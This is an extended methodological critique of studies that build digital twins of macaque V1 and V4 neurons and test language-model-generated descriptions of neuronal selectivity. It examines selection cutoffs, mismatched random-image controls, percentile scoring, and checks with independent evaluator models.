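Suppose that 1,000 neurons have a true score of 0.3 and another 1,000 have a true score of 0.5. With 75 test images, about 167 of the neurons at 0.3 pass the cutoff, with an average measured score of 0.45. About 857 of the neurons at 0.5 pass. Together, the neurons that pass have an average measured score of about 0.51 but an average true score of 0.47. Reporting their mean score from the same images used to select them would therefore overstate the quality of the twins.

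The remedy is to select neurons on one half of the test images and report their scores on the other half. The analyst should divide the images rather than the repeats, because dividing the repeats would leave the same pictures in both halves, and a neuron may score well on those pictures by chance. For V4, both versions of a picture belong in the same half. The reported score is then unbiased, but selection is less precise. With 37 images, a quarter of the neurons with a true score of 0.3 would pass the cutoff. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results at least uses every image in the final score.

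Researchers can also select neurons using the validation images, which they hold out of training to tune the model. Karantzas and colleagues reserved a fifth of their non-test images for validation, probably more than a thousand per session. The monkeys saw each one only once, so the score would have to be a single-trial correlation, and the cutoff would have to be lower. The score would also be slightly too high in V4, where the researchers used these images to decide when to stop training. But its sampling error would be small, and all 75 test images would remain available for an independent measure of how well the model predicts the selected neurons.

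Reusing the test images can also affect later checks. Karantzas and colleagues checked whether their twins identified extreme responses by taking the test images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron and finding where those images ranked among the neuron's recorded responses to the test images. The cutoff had already favored neurons whose predictions matched these recordings, which makes good ranks more likely. This can hardly matter in V1 if the cutoff removed only 10 neurons there. In V4 it removed 189, so selecting neurons on separate images would have made the check more convincing.

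Screening 1.2 million photographs on the twins doesn't reuse the test responses in this way. But because the scores are noisy, some of the twins used for screening score higher than their accuracy warrants.

### From the retained neurons to "most neurons"

Lad and colleagues conclude that short descriptions capture the selectivity of "most neurons" in macaque V1 and V4. For V4, they report that images generated from the descriptions raised the predicted response above the 95th percentile for photographs in 96.1 percent of the 205 neurons that passed the cutoff. That is 197 neurons, or half of the 394 recorded.

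| Step | V4 neurons | V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 394 | 453, 458 or about 521, depending on the source |
| Correlation to average above 0.4 | 205 | 438 |
| Generated images exceed the 95th percentile | 197 | 421 |
| Also suitable for tests of suppression | 166 | 343 |
| Generated images fall below the 5th percentile | 162 | 194 |

The twins of the other 189 V4 neurons are too poor to test the descriptions, so these neurons don't count as failures. If the descriptions worked for all 189, they would work for 98 percent of the recorded V4 neurons, and if they worked for none, 50 percent. The claim that they work for "most neurons" is therefore supported for the twins that passed, but is an extrapolation for V4 as a whole. In V1, the share is at least 93 percent if the monkeys' recordings yielded 453 neurons, but only at least 81 percent if they yielded 521.

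A reviewer of the paper by Karantzas and colleagues raised the same problem, writing that the excluded fraction of V4 appeared "large enough to cast doubt on the validity of the V4 results". The researchers answered that they had not aimed to maximize predictive performance, and that restricting the analysis to well-predicted neurons made the findings more resilient. This is a good defense of their findings in the 205 neurons, but it doesn't show whether the excluded neurons behave the same way.

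They might not. Karantzas and colleagues attribute the lower scores in V4 partly to its more complex tuning. They also cropped the images before giving them to the model, which removed surroundings that may affect a V4 neuron's response, and the model did not account for the preceding image. Some receptive fields may have extended beyond the cropped area. A neuron that depends heavily on context is therefore more likely to have a poor twin and fall below the cutoff.

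Noise is probably a smaller part of the explanation. The average explainable variance in the earlier V4 study was 0.33. With 50 repeats, a neuron at that level has a ceiling of 0.98, so a score below 0.4 would mainly reflect a poor twin. A few very unreliable neurons will fail because of noise but are unlikely to make up half of a population like this one.

The fixed V4 core also affects which neurons pass the cutoff, because a readout can only combine features that this photograph classifier already computes. A neuron that responds to something else gets a low score. The neurons that pass have preferences the classifier can approximate, and these may well be easier to describe in words. Excluding the other neurons could therefore raise the success rate of a study like that of Lad and colleagues, but nobody can tell by how much from the retained neurons alone.

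Researchers can compare the excluded neurons with the retained ones without relying on the twins, because baseline firing rate, explainable variance, receptive-field position and depth along the probe all come from the recordings. If the two groups look alike on these measures, it is more plausible that a result extends to all recorded neurons.

### The second filter for tests of suppression

To find neurons with enough background firing for tests of suppression, Karantzas and colleagues used the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs:

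$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\hat r_i - \langle \hat r\rangle}{s}\right)^3$$

where $M$ is the number of photographs and $s$ the standard deviation of the predictions. Cubing makes rare, very strong responses count heavily. A neuron that either responds fully or not at all has a skewness of 2 if it responds to about 15 percent of images, and of nearly 10 if it responds to 1 percent. The researchers called neurons with a skewness below 2 non-sparse and used only these to study suppression.

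Karantzas and colleagues chose a skewness cutoff of 2 because an exponential distribution has that skewness, and earlier work had linked exponential distributions of firing to efficient sparse codes. But they found no gap in the data at 2 or anywhere else, and Lad and colleagues call the same threshold pragmatic. A reviewer pointed out that the example neurons all had skewness below 0.75 or above 3.5, and asked to see some between 1.5 and 2.5. The researchers replied that their main findings did not depend on the exact threshold, but they added no new analyses to the revision to show this.

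The classification doesn't seem entirely stable. Karantzas and colleagues compared suppressing images for 168 non-sparse neurons in V4 and 315 in V1. Lad and colleagues, using the same threshold on twins from the same recordings, counted 166 in V4 and 343 in V1. They had 28 more in V1 even though they began with five fewer neurons overall. Small differences in the models or in how the researchers prepared the photographs could have moved neurons near the threshold across it.

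Recorded responses support having some filter of this kind. When Karantzas and colleagues looked up the test image with the lowest predicted response for each neuron, non-sparse neurons had usually fired below their baseline rate. For sparse neurons, the recorded responses to that image were spread almost evenly over the whole range, about as if the image had been picked at random. The sparse neurons' twins still reliably identified the strongest response.

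Skewness only indirectly measures whether a neuron can be suppressed. Adding the same number of spikes to every response leaves skewness unchanged, so it does not measure the baseline itself. In these data, neurons with high baselines tended to have low skewness, but skewness varied among neurons with low baselines, probably because some of them prefer features that are common in photographs. These neurons can pass the filter despite having almost no firing to suppress.

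Requiring a minimum baseline firing rate would catch these cases. Karantzas and colleagues counted V4 spikes over 100 milliseconds, so a neuron with a baseline of 1 spike per second would fire an average of 0.1 spikes in that time. If its firing is random, an image with no effect would still produce 20 silent repeats in a row about 14 percent of the time. At 5 spikes per second, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, so 20 silent repeats would be strong evidence of suppression.

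The accuracy cutoff could also remove sparse neurons before the skewness filter applies. Karantzas and colleagues plotted prediction accuracy against the skewness of the recorded responses, found only a weak relationship, and concluded that the cutoff did not systematically exclude sparse neurons. This is reassuring for moderately sparse neurons, but the plot can miss very sparse ones. A neuron that responds to one photograph in 200 has a 69 percent chance of responding to none of 75 test pictures. It would then look unresponsive and get a low score, and the plot would not show that it was sparse.

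Recorded and predicted skewness also agree only partly, with correlations of 0.54 in monkey V1, 0.66 in monkey V4, and 0.80 to 0.83 in the three mouse areas. Some of the disagreement in monkeys must come from estimating skewness with so few test pictures, since a single strong response can change the estimate considerably. Even so, with a correlation of 0.54, a V1 neuron could easily be sparse in the recordings and non-sparse on the twin.

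### One cutoff, several cutoffs or weights

A single cutoff is easy to state before the analysis begins, which prevents researchers from choosing the value that gives the best result. But a neuron at 0.41 then counts as fully trustworthy and one at 0.39 as worthless, even though 75 images are too few to tell them apart.

A sensitivity analysis repeats the main result at several cutoffs, such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and gives the number of neurons at each. The earlier V4 study used this approach to test whether neurons recorded along the same probe prefer similar images. The share of sessions with a significant similarity rose with the cutoff, reaching half at 0.4 with more than 12 neurons per session. Better twins may have produced more accurate preferred images and made a real similarity easier to detect. The higher cutoff may also have left a different set of neurons, and we can't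 separate the two explanations from the trend alone.

In an in-silico loop, the same twin selects and scores the images, so the success rate could be 96 percent for good and bad twins alike. A result that stays the same at every cutoff is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis becomes informative if the outcome is measured with something outside that twin, such as recorded responses to held-out images or the predictions of a separately trained model.

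Weighting keeps every neuron but counts well-predicted ones more. Suppose three neurons have scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and a test fails for the neuron at 0.3 and succeeds for the other two. The plain success rate is 67 percent, and a cutoff of 0.4 raises it to 100 percent. Weighting each neuron by its squared score gives weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64, and a success rate of 91 percent. A small change in a neuron's score can't abruptly change this rate, as it can with a cutoff. But the weighted rate is no longer a share of neurons, and a few excellent twins can dominate it, so the unweighted counts still need to appear beside it.

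Accuracy weights also don't make the sample more representative, since they favor the same neurons as a cutoff does. To estimate a result for all recorded neurons, the weights have to favor the kinds of neurons that the cutoff excludes more often. If 70 percent of neurons with central receptive fields pass the cutoff but only 35 percent of those with receptive fields near the edge of the picture do, each retained edge neuron should count twice as much as a retained central one. This corrects the balance between the two groups, assuming the retained edge neurons resemble the excluded ones.

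## Generating images and scoring them on the twin

Once researchers have chosen their neurons, they can generate new images for each one and use its digital twin to predict the responses. Lad and colleagues did this with images generated from written descriptions, and the images produced extreme predicted responses in almost every V4 neuron they tested. The strength of this result depends on how they scored the images, and especially on how many they tried for each neuron compared with the control.

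### From photographs to words to new pictures

The researchers gave all the ImageNet photographs the same contrast within the neuron's receptive field before ranking them on each twin. They kept the top 15 for every neuron, and also the bottom 15 for non-sparse neurons.

Gemini then captioned each photograph in one long paragraph, written "as if someone must recreate the image from your words alone". To check the captions, the researchers had Imagen redraw photographs from them and compared the redrawn pictures with photographs using DINOv3, a network that assigns similar lists of numbers to similar pictures. The redrawn pictures resembled their originals more than they resembled unrelated photographs. This is a fairly easy test, since a caption that got only the main object right might pass.

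Gemini then used the captions to write a description, which the researchers call a semantic hypothesis. It covers the key features, what can vary without changing the response, and the typical size, position and colors. The researchers worked from captions because current models compare many texts more reliably than many images.

Their account of this step is slightly inconsistent. In the results section, Gemini summarizes the exciting and suppressing captions separately, and the prompt in the appendix mentions only exciting ones. In the methods section, Gemini looks for features that distinguish the two sets. The difference matters to anyone repeating the work because 15 photographs may share a feature that most of ImageNet also shares, such as a single object near the center, and a model given only those 15 has no basis for recognizing that the feature is uninformative.

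The printed prompt also includes a sample answer, which describes a dark object filling 20 to 60 percent of the image on a pale background. Some of this sample may have leaked into descriptions of other neurons. Lad and colleagues refined the prompt on a few V4 neurons set aside for this, but they did not test how much its wording affects the results. They also generated only one description per neuron, so nobody knows how much a second one would differ.

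Gemini turned each description into 15 prompts for new images that kept the key features and varied the rest. Imagen drew one picture per prompt. Image generators are bad at placing a feature at an exact angle or position, so the researchers then adjusted each picture by rotating it through a full circle, shifting it by up to 1.5 percent of its width and height, and scaling it to between 90 and 110 percent of its size. They kept the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest when the goal was to suppress the neuron. They do not say how many versions they tried.

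Finally, they converted the predicted response to the best image into a response percentile, the share of ImageNet photographs with a weaker predicted response:

$$P(x) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of photographs with } \hat r_i < \hat r(x)}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of photographs. An exciting description passes the main test if its best image scores above the 95th percentile, and a suppressing description passes if its best image scores below the 5th.

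The methods describe only one twin for each neuron, so the researchers used the same twin to select the photographs, choose among the rotated versions, and calculate the final percentile.

### The results and their control

As a control, Lad and colleagues ran randomly selected photographs through the same search over rotations, shifts and sizes. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best image reached the top 10, 5 or 1 percent of ImageNet responses, or the bottom 10, 5 or 1 percent for suppression, with the control in parentheses. The last row gives the result expected from 15 random photographs without any search. It is not from the study, and a later calculation explains it.

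| Test | Neurons | Extreme 10% | Extreme 5% | Extreme 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 excitation | 205 | 99.5 (33.2) | 96.1 (8.8) | 84.4 (0.0) |
| V4 suppression | 166 | 99.4 (45.2) | 97.6 (13.3) | 78.9 (0.0) |
| V1 excitation | 438 | 98.4 (43.1) | 96.1 (8.1) | 80.6 (0.7) |
| V1 suppression | 343 | 59.5 (43.8) | 56.6 (23.5) | 47.8 (4.0) |
| Best of 15 random photographs | any | 79 | 54 | 14 |

Lad and colleagues attribute the gap between the descriptions and the control to the content of the descriptions, since both sets of images went through the same search. They suggest several reasons for the weak result for V1 suppression. Many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, so a single description may cover only some of them. Language and image generators may also be too imprecise for features such as an exact orientation or stripe width. But they add that an imprecise image is more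 likely to miss the narrow range of exciting images than the broad range of suppressing ones. If so, imprecision should have made excitation the harder test in V1, but it was the easier one.

### How far the 95th percentile is from the top

For any given neuron, about 64,000 of the ImageNet photographs, or one in 20, lie above the 95th percentile, and about 12,800 lie above the 99th. The 15 photographs used for each description are the top 0.0012 percent, or about one in 85,000. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that their images produce responses in the extreme range but do not necessarily match the originals.

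The size of the difference in spikes depends on the neuron. Suppose a neuron's predicted responses follow an exponential distribution, which puts it at the boundary between sparse and non-sparse neurons. Its response at the 95th percentile is 3.0 times its mean response, because $\ln 20 = 3.0$. The weakest of its 15 most activating images would be at $\ln 85{,}400 = 11.4$ times the mean. An image could therefore pass the main test while evoking only about a quarter of the response that the original photographs evoke. An image at the 99th percentile would evoke about 40 percent.

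Units in artificial networks can show the same pattern. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) lists the activations of one unit in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The top 0.01 percent of images gave activations between 6.37 and 7.84, while images ranked between the top 1 and top 10 percent gave 1.13 to 2.88. An image at the 95th percentile therefore activates this unit at most 37 percent as strongly as the top image.

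Percentiles also barely distinguish images near the top. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) used units of artificial networks to test XDream, a method for generating images that excite neurons. For one unit, trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs produced an activation of 30.67, the best of all 1.4 million produced 40.55, and the best generated image produced 72.42. The first value should be at about the 99.99th percentile and the other two at practically the 100th, although the generated image activated the unit more than twice as strongly as the best random photograph. Xiao and Kreiman instead divided each activation by the highest one in ImageNet, which gives 0.76, 1 and 1.79.

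### The best of fifteen

A random photograph has, by definition, a 5 percent chance of being above a neuron's 95th percentile. The best of $k$ independent random photographs is above it with probability

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

With 15 photographs, the chance that at least one exceeds the 95th percentile is 54 percent. It is 79 percent for the 90th percentile and 14 percent for the 99th, and the same numbers apply to suppression. These chances don't depend on the neuron or on the quality of its twin. Searching over rotations, shifts and sizes should only raise them.

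All the controls that Lad and colleagues report are far lower. In the V4 excitation control, 8.8 percent of neurons passed the 95th percentile, and none passed the 99th. The control therefore can't have used each neuron's best score from 15 independent random photographs, which a fair comparison with the best of 15 generated images would need. The paper refers to "a set of randomly selected natural images", but neither the methods nor the appendix states how many images were used for each neuron, or whether the score came from the best one. In June 2026 the project page still listed the code as "coming soon".

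The V4 percentages correspond to whole numbers of neurons, since 18 of 205 is 8.8 percent and 22 of 166 is 13.3 percent. This suggests that each neuron was judged once, perhaps on one photograph or on the median of several. In V1, no whole number of the 438 neurons tested for excitation gives the reported 8.1 percent, since 35 would be 8.0 percent and 36 would be 8.2 percent. The V1 control must have a different denominator, such as the number of images or a subset of the neurons. Lad and colleagues also write that the percentiles of the random photographs cluster near the median, which is hard to reconcile with a third of V4 neurons passing the 90th percentile.

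A matched control would change the results unevenly. For excitation at the 95th percentile, the gap would shrink from 96 against 9 percent to 96 against at least 54. If the reported 8.8 percent is the success rate of one random photograph after the search, 15 of them would succeed for up to 75 percent of the neurons:

$$1 - (1 - 0.088)^{15} = 0.75$$

The true figure would be lower if some neurons are easier to excite this way than others, because the successes would then be concentrated in those neurons.

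The result at the 99th percentile is much harder to explain by luck. Fifteen random photographs would pass for 14 percent of V4 neurons, whereas the generated images passed for 84.4 percent. To reach that rate by chance, the search would have to make each photograph equivalent to about 12 independent ones, which is a lot for a procedure that mostly rotates one picture. The descriptions of exciting features therefore probably contain real information about the twins' preferences, in V1 as well as V4, and the 99th-percentile result is better evidence for this than the headline figure.

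The results are weakest for suppressing V1 neurons. The generated images reached the bottom 5 percent for 56.6 percent of neurons, and 15 random photographs would do so for 54 percent. For the bottom 10 percent, the random photographs would do better, with 79 percent against 59.5. The descriptions seem to help only at the bottom 1 percent, with 47.8 percent against 14. But if the reported control of 4.0 percent is the rate for one photograph, 15 photographs would reach the bottom 1 percent for up to 46 percent of neurons, and even this advantage could disappear.

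The three percentages for V1 suppression are also close together. Of the 204 neurons whose best image reached the bottom 10 percent, 164 had one that also reached the bottom 1 percent. The descriptions seem to work very well for about half the neurons and fail for most of the others, a split that an average over all 343 neurons hides. For 139 neurons, none of the 15 images reached the bottom 10 percent in any rotation. With 15 random photographs, that would happen for only about 72 neurons. Images made from one description resemble each other, so they tend to fail together more often than random photographs would.

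### Giving the control the same chances

Xiao and Kreiman's method produced 10,000 images (500 generations of 20), so they compared its best image with the best of 10,000 random photographs. They also compared it with the best photograph in all of ImageNet, which was a harder test.

The equivalent control for the language study would take 15 random photographs for each neuron, apply the same rotations, shifts and sizes to them as to the generated images, and keep the best one. Repeating this 1,000 times with different photographs would show how often random images do as well as the generated ones, giving a separate p-value for each neuron. The photographs should come from the whole collection, because a control drawn from a few categories would be too easy to beat. Xiao and Kreiman found that, for units in later layers, the best images sampled from only ten ImageNet categories produced weaker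 activation than the best sampled from all categories.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. Lad and colleagues report that all the GPU work, apart from calls to Gemini, took less than an hour on a single consumer card. The control can use photographs they already have, so it requires no further image generation.

The generated images also have to match the photographs in contrast. The researchers say they equalized the contrast of the photographs they screened, but not whether they did the same for the generated images after rotating and scaling them. If they didn't, a generated image could reach a high percentile partly because it had higher contrast.

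A matched search still supplies part of what the description is supposed to predict. Orientation is one of the main features that distinguish V1 neurons from one another, but Lad and colleagues rotated every image through a full circle because Imagen can't aim for a particular angle. A description that had the orientation wrong by 90 degrees would therefore score the same as a correct one. The V1 result supports the descriptions of features such as stripe width and contrast, but it doesn't test their descriptions of orientation. Researchers could test orientation separately by reading the angle from the description, drawing a grating at that angle, and comparing its predicted response with the predicted responses to gratings at other angles.

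### Images made for other neurons

Random photographs may differ from the generated pictures in style as well as content. Imagen made all the generated pictures from vivid, detailed prompts, and they may have cleaner shapes and sharper edges than an average photograph. If many neurons respond to such pictures whatever they depict, the style would raise the scores and make the descriptions look more accurate than they are.

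Some evidence suggests a small effect of this kind in artificial networks. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make pictures of objects from ImageNet categories and ran them through four image classifiers. The units for those categories tended to respond slightly more to the generated images than to real photographs of the same objects, though the two ranges of responses overlapped heavily.

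Images made for other neurons are a better control, because they come from the same generator and the same kind of prompt. Kopf and colleagues checked their scoring method in a similar way, scoring each unit once with images of its own category and once with images of a randomly chosen category. Only images of the unit's own category produced high scores.

For V4, Lad and colleagues already have 205 sets of 15 exciting images. A researcher could run every set through every twin, with the same search each time, and count how many of the other 204 sets excite each neuron less than its own set does. If the descriptions were interchangeable, a neuron's own set would rank above half of the others on average and would come first for only about one neuron in 205. Some neurons have nearly the same preferences, so even perfect descriptions would not always put a neuron's own set first, and the average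 rank is more informative than the number of first places.

This control would be especially useful in V1, where most neurons prefer edges or gratings and differ mainly in orientation, stripe width and position. Once the search has removed differences in orientation, a striped picture made for one neuron may excite many others. A 96.1 percent success rate could then occur even if all 438 descriptions were versions of "high-contrast stripes", and a comparison with random photographs wouldn't reveal the problem.

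One of the study's analyses partly answers this objection. Lad and colleagues predicted how the whole population responds to each neuron's most activating photographs, and used these predictions to calculate how similar each pair of neurons is. They did the same with the generated images. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. When they shuffled the neurons, 95 percent of the correlations were below 0.03. So the generated images retain some of what distinguishes one neuron from another, but clearly less in V1, even though the success rate for excitation was just as high there.

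### Scoring the whole set

The best of 15 images can score well even if most of the set fails. If each generated image independently had a 19 percent chance of passing the 95th percentile, about four in five images would fail, but the best of 15 would still pass for 96 percent of neurons, as in the study. The real success rate per image is probably higher, because images from the same description tend to succeed or fail together. Lad and colleagues plot median percentiles across V4 neurons, which would help to show how well typical images do, but their headline percentages count only the best image.

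If the median of the set passes the 95th percentile, at least half of the images do. For 15 photographs chosen at random, the chance of the median passing is less than one in a million.

Kopf and colleagues score the entire set with a measure called AUC. It takes every possible pair of one generated image and one control photograph, and gives the share of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation:

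$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

where $a$ runs over the activations for the $n$ control photographs and $b$ over those for the $m$ generated images. This is the average response percentile of the generated images, divided by 100. For 50 units of the classifier ResNet18, the mean AUC was 0.98 with the correct category and 0.47 with a random one. A random description should score close to 0.5 however many images it produces, so nobody has to match the number of attempts.

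The average percentile still levels off near the top, so Kopf and colleagues combine it with a measure of activation strength. They subtract the control photographs' mean activation from the generated images' mean and divide by the controls' standard deviation. ResNet18 scored 6.46 with correct categories and −0.11 with random ones. *LINE* (2026), which describes units of vision models in words, uses the same formula.

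Any measure needs a control reported next to it. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) gives both for every unit it labels. For the unit labeled "building", 81 percent of the building images met the study's criterion for activation, but 73 percent of the other images did too, which makes the first figure less convincing. For a unit labeled "cross_walk", the figures were 91 and 29 percent.

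### Comparison with the neuron's own best photographs

The description comes from 15 particular photographs, so the most direct test is whether the new images work as well as those. Lad and colleagues call this comparison a natural next step. One way to make it is

$$s = \frac{\hat r_{\text{gen}} - \hat r_{\text{typ}}}{\hat r_{\text{MAI}} - \hat r_{\text{typ}}}$$

where $\hat r_{\text{gen}}$ is the median predicted response to the generated images, $\hat r_{\text{MAI}}$ the median for the 15 most activating photographs, and $\hat r_{\text{typ}}$ the median for all photographs. A score of 0 means the new images do no better than a typical photograph, and a score of 1 means they match the originals. Replacing the most activating images with the least activating ones gives the score for suppression. For a neuron with a typical response of 2 spikes, 12 for its best photographs and 5 for the generated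 images, the score is 0.3, even though 5 spikes may well be above the 95th percentile.

Here too, the search has to be the same for the generated images and the photographs. Rotating only the generated images until they work best would favor them. The photographs also have an advantage, since they are the highest-scoring of 1.2 million and some of them ranked that high because the twin overestimates the response. A score somewhat below 1 is therefore not a bad result.

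*NeuroVolve* (2025), a method for generating images that activate chosen regions of the human brain, includes this kind of comparison between the top 100 natural photographs and the top 100 generated images for each region. The same model of the participant's brain responses both ranked and evaluated the images, so the paper describes the result as a characterization of predicted responses "rather than an independent statistical validation". The same qualification applies to any score discussed here that comes from the twin that selected the images.

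### Descriptions that are too narrow

A description that passes all these tests may still cover only part of what excites the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets, meaning dogs and cats. If the unit is described as a "dog" unit, every generated dog will activate it, but the test won't show that cats do too, because the description only leads to images of dogs.

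Testing a description on generated images measures its precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. It doesn't measure recall, the share of activating images that fit the description. For a unit that responds to pets, "dog" has perfect precision, while "animal" has perfect recall but lower precision because bears don't activate the unit.

Lad and colleagues found an example of this in V4, a neuron that responded to eye-like shapes on backgrounds of various colors. The description identified the shape, but the generated images did not capture how much the background could vary. The images still reached extreme percentiles because an image needs to show only one of the combinations the neuron responds to.

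Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether common scores drop when a description is too narrow. They took units with known labels and deleted half of the correct labels at random. The mean difference in activation dropped for only 60 percent of units, and the type of AUC that Kopf and colleagues use dropped for only 53 percent. The correlation between labels and activations dropped for 99 percent. It also dropped for nearly all units when the researchers made the labels too broad.

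They recommend combining generated images with a test on existing ones. For a digital twin, a researcher could draw random photographs from ImageNet, leave out the 15 the description was based on, and have a language model judge from captions how well the description fits each one. The correlation between these judgments and the twin's predicted responses would fall if the description were too narrow or too broad.

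The sample has to be random, which makes the test expensive for selective neurons. If only one photograph in 1,000 contains the preferred feature, a sample of 10,000 has about ten useful examples. Oikarinen and colleagues found that adding extra photographs from the top of the ranking to save money spoils the measure. When half of the sample came from the most activating inputs, the correlation often failed to drop for descriptions that were too broad. A cheaper option is to measure recall on highly activating photographs that were not among the original 15, measure precision on the generated images, and report both together.

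## Checks that need no new recording

When the same twin selects the images and scores them, a high score can reflect the twin's errors as well as the neuron's preferences. Researchers can look for such errors without making new recordings, either by scoring the images on a second model or by using responses they have already recorded. Both checks take little work, but they miss some kinds of error.

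### How optimization finds a twin's errors

Suppose an image changes by a small pattern $\delta$, and let $g$ be the slope of the twin's error with respect to each of the image's $d$ pixels. The error then changes by about $g \cdot \delta$. For a random pattern of fixed total contrast, the typical size of this change is

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The worst pattern, one that lines up exactly with $g$, changes the error by $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a typical random pattern of the same contrast. The macaque V1 twin takes images of 93 by 93 pixels, so for this twin the factor is 93. A photograph lines up with $g$ only by chance, so a good score on photographs is weak evidence that the twin is accurate on such patterns. The slope of the prediction combines the slope of the neuron's real response with the slope of the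 error, so an optimizer that follows it increases both.

Images that exploit a model's errors in this way are called adversarial. One common sign in an MEI is fine-grained noise. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, warn that the problem gets worse as twins become deeper and more complex, because the synthesized image can then fit the network's peculiarities instead of the neuron.

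Some evidence suggests that twins are too sensitive to small changes in an image. In *Beyond Single Neurons*, Liscai, Luconi and colleagues (2025) ran natural images through a twin of mouse visual cortex and split the predicted activity of the V1 population into independent patterns, ordered by variance. The variance of the $k$-th pattern falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$. In recordings from mice, $\alpha$ is about 1.04, but in the twin it was 0.82. At those values, the hundredth pattern has 0.8 percent of the variance of the first in the animal and 2.3 percent in the twin. According to the theory behind this measure, an exponent below 1 means tiny changes in the image can cause large changes in the population's response.

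More accurate twins had the same fault, including one with a different architecture that predicted single neurons better. Regularizing the model during training to make it more robust brought its predicted population responses closer to the recorded ones. The result concerns whole populations, so it doesn't show how easily an optimizer could find images for which a single neuron's twin predicts the wrong response.

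Karantzas and colleagues had some protection against adversarial images. Their V4 twin is built on a version of ResNet50 that its makers trained on deliberately altered photographs, so that small alterations would affect it less. The researchers also restricted the synthesis. For V4, they fixed the amounts of coarse and fine detail in the image at the average of 10,000 photographs, so the optimizer could only rearrange that detail. For V1, the optimizer could change the pixels directly. In both areas, each step averaged the gradients from four slightly shifted copies of the image, so a pattern that worked only at one exact position gained little.

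Lad and colleagues never adjusted individual pixels, so adversarial patterns are less of a concern in their generated images. The main risk comes from the photographs used to train the models.

### Models trained on the same photographs

The language study used ImageNet, directly or indirectly, at every stage. The photographs it screened came from ImageNet, and the core of the V4 twin was trained to classify photographs. Lad and colleagues add that the training data of Gemini, which wrote the captions, and Imagen, which generated the pictures, overlap heavily with ImageNet. During the recordings, the monkeys mostly saw pictures from 964 ImageNet categories.

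Gemini is therefore likely to describe common ImageNet features well, Imagen to draw them well, and the twin's core to represent them well. The stages can then give consistent results even if the neuron prefers something else. Suppose a V4 neuron responds to any dark, round spot with a highlight. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog categories, so a classifier trained on it needs features that respond to dogs' faces. If the readout relies on those features, the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses may all be of dogs. Gemini would describe glossy eyes surrounded by fur, Imagen would draw them, and the twin would predict a strong response. Nothing in the loop would reveal that the fur is irrelevant to the neuron, or that a plain black disc would have worked better.

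Lad and colleagues raise this concern and answer it with their random-image control. Random ImageNet photographs go through the same twin, with the same biases, but produce extreme predictions far less often than the generated images do. The researchers conclude that shared biases alone can't explain the success of the generated images, and that the descriptions must contain information specific to each neuron.

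This answer works against one version of the objection, in which the twin responds strongly to anything that looks like ImageNet, though even there the unequal number of attempts weakens the control. It doesn't help with the dog example. Pictures of dogs' eyes would excite that twin and random photographs wouldn't, whether or not the twin was right about the neuron. The control compares the descriptions with the twin's preferences, and the objection is that those preferences may differ from the neuron's.

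Lad and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the control can't show whether the descriptions hold for images unlike ImageNet, and that their success rates are conditional on an "ImageNet-centric ecosystem". They propose repeating the work with scientific images, artworks or synthetic pictures, preferably using twins whose cores were trained on different image collections.

Karantzas and colleagues already have some relevant data. In some V4 sessions, the monkeys also saw computer-rendered scenes, each with one simple object, such as a sphere or cone, in front of a background, both with randomly chosen textures. Twins trained only on ImageNet photographs predicted the responses to these scenes about as well as the responses to photographs, though the paper states this without showing the data. The V4 twins therefore aren't limited to ImageNet pictures. But this result concerns average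 accuracy, and a twin that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the images it ranks highest.

### Scoring the images on a second model

A more direct check is to score the images on an evaluator model that was not used to choose them. If an image scores high because of a peculiarity of the generator twin, a separately trained evaluator should predict a weaker response.

Karantzas and colleagues built evaluators for macaque V1 and V4. For V1, they trained another group of models with the same ConvNeXt architecture. For V4, they used a different architecture, because their V4 twin has a fixed, pretrained core and retraining the twin would change only the small readouts. Two sets of readouts trained on the same features and recordings will make nearly the same predictions, so an image that exploits a fault in the core will get a high score from both.

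The V4 evaluator is the attention model that Pierzchlewicz and colleagues introduced. Its core is a small network with four layers that learned only from neural recordings, so it has no classifier's features to inherit. Its readout also works differently. The usual readout takes features from one fixed position for each neuron, whereas the attention readout gives every position $p$ a weight that depends on the image:

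$$a_n(p) = \frac{\exp\left(q_n \cdot k_p/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{p'} \exp\left(q_n \cdot k_{p'}/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $k_p$ is a vector summarizing what the image contains at position $p$, $q_n$ is a vector representing a pattern learned for neuron $n$, and $d_k$ is the length of both vectors. Positions that match the pattern get more weight. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues chose this design because the receptive fields of V4 neurons can shift with attention.

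On 1,244 V4 neurons from the earlier study, the attention model predicted responses 12 percent better than the ResNet50 twin did. It also better predicted the recorded responses to 48 MEIs, even though the ResNet50 twin had generated those images. That makes it a strong choice of evaluator. It also comes close to what Lad and colleagues ask for, a twin whose core did not learn from the same labeled photographs. Running the generated images through it would require no new recording.

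The V1 evaluator is less clearly independent. Karantzas and colleagues write that the V1 cores start from different random initializations, but they also say that the V1 core uses ConvNeXt's published weights, and they describe only the evaluator's readout as trained from scratch. If both cores began with the published weights, the objection to retraining the V4 twin also applies to V1, but less strongly because fine-tuning on the recordings changed the V1 cores.

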